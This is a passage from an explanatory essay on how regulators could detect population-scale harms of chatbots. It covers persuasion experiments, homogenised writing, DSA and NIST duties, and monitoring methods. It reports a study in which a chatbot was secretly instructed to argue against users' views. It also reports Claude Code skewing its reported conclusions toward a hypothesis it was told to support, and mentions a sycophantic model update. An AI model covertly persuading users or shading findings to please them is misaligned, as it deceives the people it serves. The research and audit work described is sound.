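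*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. With rates of 0.0001 and 0.000105, *n* is about 64 million. The trial would then expect 6,400 cases in one group and 6,720 in the other. Chance alone typically moves the difference between the groups by about 115 cases, so a smaller trial could easily miss the extra 320.

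No university can recruit 128 million people, but the largest chatbot companies have that many users and could keep a random 64 million of them on an old version for a year. That would compare two versions of the chatbot, so it would miss any harm that both cause. Also, neither the company nor the hospitals know both who uses the chatbot and who went to hospital.

A change is much easier to study when everyone can report it in a survey. To detect an average shift of 0.034 standard deviations, a trial would need about 14,000 people per group, or fewer if researchers also measured everyone at the start. Political opinions can be studied this way, and the evidence on them is unusually good.

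### How far chatbots can shift opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults who talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and at least a third of the effect remained a month later.

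Tailoring arguments to what a chatbot knew about each person, which many people had feared, added less than half a point on average to the shift in opinion. Instructing the models to supply facts and evidence worked better, shifting opinion by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade could also make a large difference, and it made a small open model as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

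Many of the same researchers then tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 6,923 people as the audience (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

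The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on donations.

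All these people had agreed to a conversation in which the AI set out to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot similar to commercial ones and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of those users had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

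| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point, within the margin of error | 21 percentage points |

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen an argument about it. The researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but by the end 40% of the group had never seen such an argument. Those who had seen one didn't change their minds much, presumably because a passing remark is weaker than a full discussion. Users of the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to find it biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

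This is good evidence against the strongest fear, that a company could quietly swing a country's politics by rewriting its chatbot's instructions. Basic income should have been an easy subject on which to shift opinion, because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to everyday talk about jobs and money. Elections come up less often. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 involved elections or voting, and only about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

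The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a company trained a model to persuade instead of just instructing it, or kept trying for years. Even a shift of one percentage point, if real, could decide a close election. People also raise some subjects far more often than politics. Health was the most common topic in the chat histories Karnam and colleagues collected, so a chatbot with a slight bias for or against a treatment would have many more opportunities to influence its users. Nobody has run a comparable field experiment on health advice.

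### Whether people come to write and think alike

The evidence that AI makes people's work more similar is reasonably consistent, but the average effect is small. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper on the same analysis, estimates the effect at about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers told PsyPost that the effect also appeared in real-world settings.

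Using a different company's chatbot may not do much to keep people's writing from becoming more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which people's writing styles converged even when they wrote with models from different companies. In the experiment Ghosh and colleagues described, models from several companies also gave the same two metaphors for time.

Texts can be similar in wording but differ in ideas. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes a study of 880,000 texts in which language models made the writing more uniform but left the core content the same. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a similar pattern when people supplied the ideas and AI polished the wording.

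Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated the two more precisely by comparing 61,565 programs submitted to 285 data science competitions between 2019 and mid-2026. Such programs often need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a comic novel, and by May 2026 almost 92% of the programs with a seed used it. Variable names and routine steps also became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, but problem-solving methods stayed as varied as before.

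Burtch suggests that people still choose the method themselves and leave the details to the AI, so only the details converge. Competitions also reward original solutions, which may have preserved some variety. If he is right, the woman who asks a chatbot how to word a message to her friend risks only a generic message. But if she asks whether to end the friendship, she leaves the decision to the chatbot, which may give many other people the same advice.

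*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of variety in research methods. The researchers had two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Codex used as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code ran nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex. But when the researchers told Claude Code to look for results supporting the hypothesis, the share of its reports supporting it rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates barely changed. If many users ask the same leading question, they can all get the same wrong conclusion from different analyses.

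Some reported convergence may not exist. Researchers often measure how similar texts are by converting each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined an earlier study by Liu, which had found that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release. They replaced each comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any real similarity, and still reproduced 81% of the difference Liu had found between conservatives and liberals. Once they controlled for length, the difference disappeared. A regulator who used this measure to monitor sameness could mistake a trend toward longer comments for an effect of AI.

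Chatbots probably make people's wording more alike, which is a modest harm. The evidence that they narrow people's ideas is weaker, and few studies have looked for shared errors in the decisions people make on a chatbot's advice. Those errors would matter most, and checking replies one at a time can't reveal them. Burtch proposes that auditors also ask what would happen if a very large number of people followed the same acceptable suggestion.

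### Who can monitor a population

Several methods could detect population-scale effects, but each covers only part of the problem, and providers control most of the data.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) | Risks across the whole EU service | Anything the provider doesn't measure | The provider, though auditors and the European Commission can check |
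| Researcher access under Article 40 of the DSA | Risks that outsiders choose to study | Users' lives outside the chatbot | The provider, but a regulator can order access |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | Rare patterns in what people and chatbots write | What happens to people afterwards | The provider |
| Staggered release | Small differences between two versions | Harm that both versions cause | The provider |
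| Repeated outside audits | Changes in the answers to fixed questions | Answers that depend on a user's history | The auditor |
| Public health surveillance | Illness, including among people who don't use chatbots | Which chatbot or version was involved | Health services and researchers |

**Articles 34 and 40** place legal duties on the largest platforms and search engines. ChatGPT has been designated a very large search engine, so from January 2027 Article 34 will require OpenAI to assess systemic risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include effects on elections, public health, children and mental wellbeing. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment must also cover the new advertising system and how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects news publishers. But the provider writes the assessment and Article 34 doesn't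 prescribe a method, so a company could describe the risk of loneliness at length without measuring how lonely any of its users are.

Article 40 partly makes up for this by letting outside researchers investigate their own questions. Those vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU or to check whether a company's safeguards work. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. The article also gives a wider group of researchers access to publicly available data. This helps them study social networks much more than chatbots, because almost all chatbot conversations are private.

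Vetted researchers could ask OpenAI for the results of its own experiments, or for the rate at which ChatGPT refers suicidal users to a crisis line in each EU language. The conversations themselves will be harder to access, because they contain health data and other people's secrets. A provider can also ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

**Analysis by providers.** Software can sort and summarise conversations so that staff see patterns without reading individual chats. Sharma and colleagues used this method on their 1.5 million Claude conversations and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. An outside researcher with a few thousand donated chat histories could not measure such patterns nearly as precisely. But the analysis covers only what people type, so it cannot establish whether a user who sounded desperate was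 in hospital a few days later.

Measured rates also depend on the definitions used. According to OpenAI, clinicians judging whether ChatGPT's replies to people in distress were acceptable agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. The company also warned that its future figures may not be comparable with its past ones. Regulators could require providers to keep at least one definition fixed for several years so that rates from different years could be compared.

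The most reliable way to find out what an update does is to release it to a random group of users first and compare them with users who don't have it yet. Providers already run such comparisons to see which version people like better. They could add a short survey on sleep, loneliness or contact with friends, and regulators could require them to publish the results.

Outsiders can run a simpler check by sending a chatbot the same questions every week. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so this kind of audit could expose it. The audit works best if the chatbot pushes everyone in the same direction. The researchers' own covert chatbot argued against each user's existing view, so an auditor would have needed test accounts that expressed opinions.

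Chatbot providers' data cover only people who use their products. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Parikh, McCormick and colleagues compare relying on these data to studying the effects of smoking with data from cigarette buyers alone. They want researchers to follow large groups of people over time, as public health researchers do for diet or air pollution. In one of their examples, researchers would follow teenagers without depression for a year, track their chatbot use through surveys and phone records, and count new cases of depression. Teenagers who are already struggling may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, so the researchers would have to measure mental health carefully at the start.

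Health statistics alone are unlikely to settle the matter. In a country with 60 million chatbot users, there would normally be 6,000 cases a year among them of the outcome that has a yearly rate of 10 in 100,000, and a 5% rise would add 300. Statisticians could tell that such a rise was more than chance, but a recession or a change in how doctors record diagnoses could easily cause one of the same size.

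Changes in the law can help separate these causes. Parikh and colleagues suggest comparing people before and after a government or company changes the rules. New York's limit on what chatbots may remember about minors takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Pennsylvania had not passed a companion chatbot law by September 2026. If emergency visits for self-harm among teenagers then fell in New York but not in Pennsylvania, that would be evidence that chatbots' memory had been harmful. The comparison would fail if companies applied New York's limit nationwide, and it could detect only a fairly large effect.

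To find smaller effects, researchers would have to link chatbot use to health records. Denmark and its Nordic neighbours already link health records to other data for research, under strict controls. A study there could ask volunteers to let a chatbot provider share how often they used its chatbot and which version they had, but not their conversations. Such a study would still be too small to detect the 5% rise in a rare emergency, but it could detect changes in more common outcomes, such as new antidepressant prescriptions.

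## Deciding whether to repair a framework or replace it

When an old procedure fails, a regulator can adjust it, as the European Commission did when it applied the concept of intended purpose to chatbots. Or the regulator can stop relying on purpose and regulate something else, such as the model, the company, the system's competence, the kind of product companies sell or what people do with AI. Each option has serious advocates, but each drops some inherited assumptions and adds new ones, which can also fail.

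### Regulating what people do with AI

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which society absorbed gradually. They would rather make existing institutions more resilient than restrict models. One of their arguments is that a model lacks information about the context of its use. A persuasive email could be meant to sell shoes or steal a password, so they think the main defences belong elsewhere, such as in email filters. US officials took a similar view of existing law in 2023, when Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books".

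Rules about how a technology is used, such as a lender's duty to explain rejections to applicants, stay relevant when the technology changes. They also don't restrict harmless uses.

This approach no longer requires the provider to state a purpose in advance. It still assumes that uses are separable, because each falls under its own body of law, and it adds the assumption that someone other than the person at risk is responsible for each important use. That is true of the lender but not of the man in Ohio who asked about his insulin. The argument that adoption is gradual is also weaker for home use. The man needed only a phone, whereas a hospital has to buy a chatbot, train its staff and satisfy its lawyers.

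In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) call the approach of the EU AI Act, which sorts systems largely by use, "arguably appropriate" even for generative AI. They criticize how it applies to agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Act rests on the unstated assumptions that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a clear role.

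Gardhouse and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. They stress that such failures don't result from one wrong output. The same was true of the problem with the twenty replies about the cancelled dinners, even though that chatbot was only talking. The Act's approach may therefore need more repair for ordinary chatbots than they suggest.

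### Regulating the model or the company

Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator can supervise all of them. Correcting a fault in a model can also improve every product that uses it. These are the best arguments for rules like the EU's systemic-risk track, which apply regardless of the purpose the provider states.

Such rules assume that the risk lies in the model and that testers can find it before release. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe three ways in which a system can become more capable without a better model:

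- **More computation per answer.** With a new technique of this kind, a small open model matched larger ones such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A legal threshold based on training takes no account of this.
- **Better tools.** Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw.
- **Restricted assets.** A government could connect a model to classified data that its developer never had.

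They accept that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve, and they want to supplement rules for models, not abolish them.

Their examples mostly concern dangerous capabilities, but the argument also applies to conversation. Suppose two companies build products on the same model. One sells a homework helper that deletes every chat at midnight. The other sells a companion that remembers everything and messages users when they are away, and the company earns more the longer they stay. A regulator who tested only the model would get the same result for both.

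Rules for companies could cover those commercial decisions. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the largest AI developers as organisations, rather than basing rules on each model's properties. Such rules can require channels for reporting concerns, safety committees or even a licence. They might have helped in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

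This approach assumes that a well-run company makes safe products and that the worst risks come from companies large enough to regulate. Goemans and colleagues warn that it works poorly for models anyone can download, may protect established companies from competition and can turn into box-ticking.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines the two approaches. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and adds duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Harm that builds up over months in separate conversations doesn't meet that definition, however many people it affects.

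### Licensing competence or returning to specialised tools

Eric Bressman and colleagues have proposed in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that regulators license clinical AI somewhat as they license clinicians, and the FDA's competency proposal rests on a similar idea. Their best argument is that society already trusts doctors with cases they were never tested on. Licensing no longer assumes a fixed task, but it keeps the boundaries between professions. It also adds the assumption that success on a selection of cases predicts success on others, and that assumption is less safe for models than for people.

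Ghosh and colleagues would change the products instead. They want more tools that accept defined inputs, produce results users can check and leave people to frame the problem. A user might move a slider and watch the output change, without a conversation that suggests someone is there. They propose that governments encourage such tools by buying them for schools, hospitals and public offices.

This would restore most of the inherited assumptions, so the old procedures would work again. But it adds the assumption that people will choose the specialised tools. A police force can order its staff to use them, but the woman who asked about her loan, her rash and her divorce would need three tools and would have to know which kind of problem she had before asking. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that conversation helps some people with disabilities and people learning a language, and that specialised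 tools would reproduce some harms if they depended on the same few suppliers of computing power.

| What to regulate | Assumptions it drops | Assumptions it keeps | What it newly assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | The provider can state the context in advance | Functions are separable; harm falls on identifiable people | Someone other than the person at risk is responsible for each use |
| Models | The context is known; functions are separable | The product stays as tested | Risk lies in the model, not in memory, interface or business incentives |
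| Companies | The context is known; the product stays as tested | Harm comes to the company's attention | Good organisation produces safe products |
| Competence | The system has one fixed task | Functions are separable by profession | Results on selected cases predict the rest |
| The kind of product on sale | Few, because it restores the old conditions | Most of them | People will choose specialised tools |

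For chatbots that people use at home, the finished product seems a better target than any of these on its own. Memory, interface and commercial incentives affect how it behaves, and a regulator can examine it without first listing its uses. Goemans and colleagues call this approach system governance and note that product liability, consumer and data protection law often already apply to such products. But so many companies build products on general-purpose models that a regulator may struggle to identify which products matter.

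### What search engines, feeds and spreadsheets already taught

One objection is that narrow AI is an idealised baseline. Search engines answer questions on every subject, people scroll through social media feeds for years, and office software does thousands of jobs. All three had huge numbers of users before ChatGPT. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares language models with older systems such as markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a complicated world to simpler summaries and can operate without regard for the people they affect.

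Search engines and feeds already had no known context of use and no professional between the system and the user, and the products kept changing. Feeds also involved sustained use and had population-scale effects. Regulators therefore have some experience to draw on.

Spreadsheets are the best example in favor of regulating how a tool is used rather than the tool itself. In 2012 JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives. Its risk model relied partly on spreadsheets, and one calculation divided by a sum instead of an average, which understated the risk. US and British regulators fined the bank about $920 million over failures in its controls, and nobody suggested that the software's maker should have foreseen the trade.

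For search engines, regulators chose to address practices that matter whatever the user is looking for. The Federal Trade Commission told search companies in 2002, and again in 2013, to distinguish paid results clearly from the rest. Chatbots with advertising could follow the same rule.

Social media regulation shows the risk of delay. For years, regulators focused on individual posts, much as chatbot graders focus on individual replies. The Digital Services Act added assessments of the whole service, but this requirement didn't apply to the largest platforms until 2023, when Facebook was 19 years old.

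Researchers also learned to test feeds with experiments. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks in 2018 and found a small improvement in wellbeing. In 2020 academics working with Meta gave some users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in political polarisation. Zhao and colleagues have since used the first method with chatbots, but the second needs the company's cooperation or a legal right to demand it.

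Conversation adds problems these precedents don't cover. A search engine has traditionally sent people to pages with their own publishers, whom medical or financial regulators could sometimes reach. Ghosh and colleagues point out that users had to compare those pages, and that a spreadsheet shows its formulas, whereas a chatbot presents one finished answer. Users can no longer see the many authors whose writing shaped that answer.

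This can make responsibility clearer. US law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, but that protection fits poorly when a company's own system wrote the words, and courts have not settled whether it applies.

People also tell a chatbot things that a feed could only infer from their clicks. A user can start with homework and move on to her distress in the same conversation, which Ghosh and colleagues call "progressive conversational escalation". The chatbot then replies to her account of events, and usually nobody else sees the exchange, whereas friends can notice an alarming public post.

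Chatbots should be easier to supervise than feeds in one respect. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes that the models behind feeds are cheap to retrain and can change much faster than the largest language models. This advantage is limited because a company can still rewrite its chatbot's standing instructions in hours.

### How to audit a framework

A regulator doesn't have to choose one target for the whole of a framework, because some of its duties may work well while others fail. She can examine them one at a time:

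1. List each duty and who has to perform it.
2. Write down what has to be true for the duty to work, using a narrow system such as the bank's scoring model as a comparison.
3. Try the duty on a real chatbot and several known harms. Record whether the duty proves impossible, gives a wrong answer or misses the harm.
4. Ask whether more money, expertise or cooperation would solve the problem. If so, keep the duty and provide them.
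5. Otherwise, see whether a different measure, date or responsible party would achieve the same aim. If so, repair the duty. If not, replace it.
6. Check what the new version assumes.

For the third step, she can draw on experiments, patients' accounts or court records.

### Six duties in NIST's framework

The framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is a good test case because it isn't tied to any one use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, so its "duties" are recommended outcomes. The *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists 72 of them under four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage). The generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), adds suggested actions for some of these outcomes. The table applies the audit to a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot to the public.

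| Duty | Assumption behind it | Result of the test | What the profile adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1.1: document intended purposes and settings | The context is known in advance | Nobody can complete it for "any task" | Consider how broad the scope is, and record observed use | Repair |
| Map 3.5: define and document human oversight | A professional checks the output | Correct paperwork misses advice that people follow at home | Nothing under this duty | Keep for deployers, replace for home use |
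| Measure 2.3: demonstrate performance in conditions like those of actual use | Testers can reproduce those conditions | Short tests can give a wrong answer | Benchmarks, validated methods and a test environment | Repair |
| Measure 2.11: evaluate fairness and bias | The system makes a defined decision about people | Nobody can run one test for every use | Different methods for decisions and for open-ended text | Keep, with the profile's changes |
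| Govern 4.3: enable testing, incident identification and information sharing | Harm is a recognisable event | Correct reporting misses gradual harm | Minimum contents for an incident report | Repair |
| Manage 1.4: document the "sum of all unmitigated risks" | Individual harms add up to the total | A correct sum misses shared errors | Nothing under this duty | Replace |

Map 1.1 fails as a forecast but could work as a running record. The profile suggests documenting "observed usage patterns" and setting up a system that warns when the AI is used in a new domain, where earlier assumptions may no longer hold. A chatbot company could publish the main uses every three months and assess any sensitive use that passes a set threshold. With 1.2 billion weekly users, a 1% threshold would be 12 million people, so rare but dangerous uses would need a lower one. This repair assumes that software can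 classify private conversations accurately without exposing them.

Map 3.5 still makes sense for the bank, which can name the loan officer and measure how often she catches errors. A chatbot company can also document how its staff review flagged conversations, but no staff member would check the chatbot's insulin advice before the man followed it. Home use would need a different duty, such as requiring the company to show that the chatbot recognises dangerous questions and refers people to someone qualified.

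Measure 2.3 is sound in principle, because a test should resemble real use. But none of the four actions the profile adds mentions repeated questions, long conversations or accounts with stored memories, so a company could follow all four and still report only a score from single questions. NIST warns elsewhere in the profile against drawing conclusions from "narrow, non-systematic, and anecdotal assessments". It could build on that warning by specifying how many repetitions and turns a test should include.

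Measure 2.11 shows that a repair can work. The profile recommends standard fairness measures for processes with "categorical or numeric outcomes", such as approving a loan. For other text, it suggests methods such as testing with different groups, changing details in prompts and having people check a sample of real output. This distinction answers much of the criticism from Anthis and colleagues, who doubted that any single measure could cover every use. The methods still can't establish that a chatbot is fair in all its uses, but they give testers useful checks to run.

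**Govern 4.3** needs a better incident report form. The profile lists "Date of Incident" among the minimum contents of a report, but the case of the man in Lille, who entered hospital after seven months of conversations, has no single date. A report could instead record when the pattern began and ended, roughly how many conversations it involved and which versions of the model took part. That would let people report gradual harm, though someone would still have to recognise it.

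Manage 1.4 needs the most change. Even a correct sum would hide the good borrowers whom all five banks refuse because the banks share one model. The duty also covers only risks to end users and to organisations that acquire the system, so the calculation might leave out the rejected applicants. Elsewhere in the profile, NIST suggests special risk levels for algorithmic monoculture but doesn't connect them to this duty. A replacement could require companies to measure shared errors and population-scale effects directly, for example during a staged release.

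The audit also shows that NIST's profile is at least a partial exception to Pasandi and Pasandi's claim that every major governance framework treats AI as a tool. The profile lists "emotional entanglement" as a risk and advises organisations to consider it before they retire a system. OpenAI later faced this problem with GPT-4o. But the profile doesn't explain how to measure entanglement. Its working group concentrated on governance, the origins of content, testing before release and incident disclosure, which helps explain why many of the suggested actions concern labels and watermarks.

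NIST is revising the main framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Those instructions don't address any of the failures in the table, and they could weaken the fairness duty, depending on how NIST interprets them.

Some of NIST's other work is more promising. According to *NIST AI 600-1*, an anonymous web page on ai-era.pages.dev, a March 2026 NIST report on monitoring deployed AI found that human factors were the biggest blind spot. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof concerns security, but a company could use the same cycle to look for bad advice or users' dependence on a chatbot.

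NIST could make most of these repairs without rewriting the framework, because it already uses profiles to adapt the framework. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that NIST published a concept note in April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure, covering energy, water and transport. A profile for chatbots that people use at home could set standards for long conversations, stored memory and gradual harm. Companies could still ignore that profile unless a law or a large customer required it.
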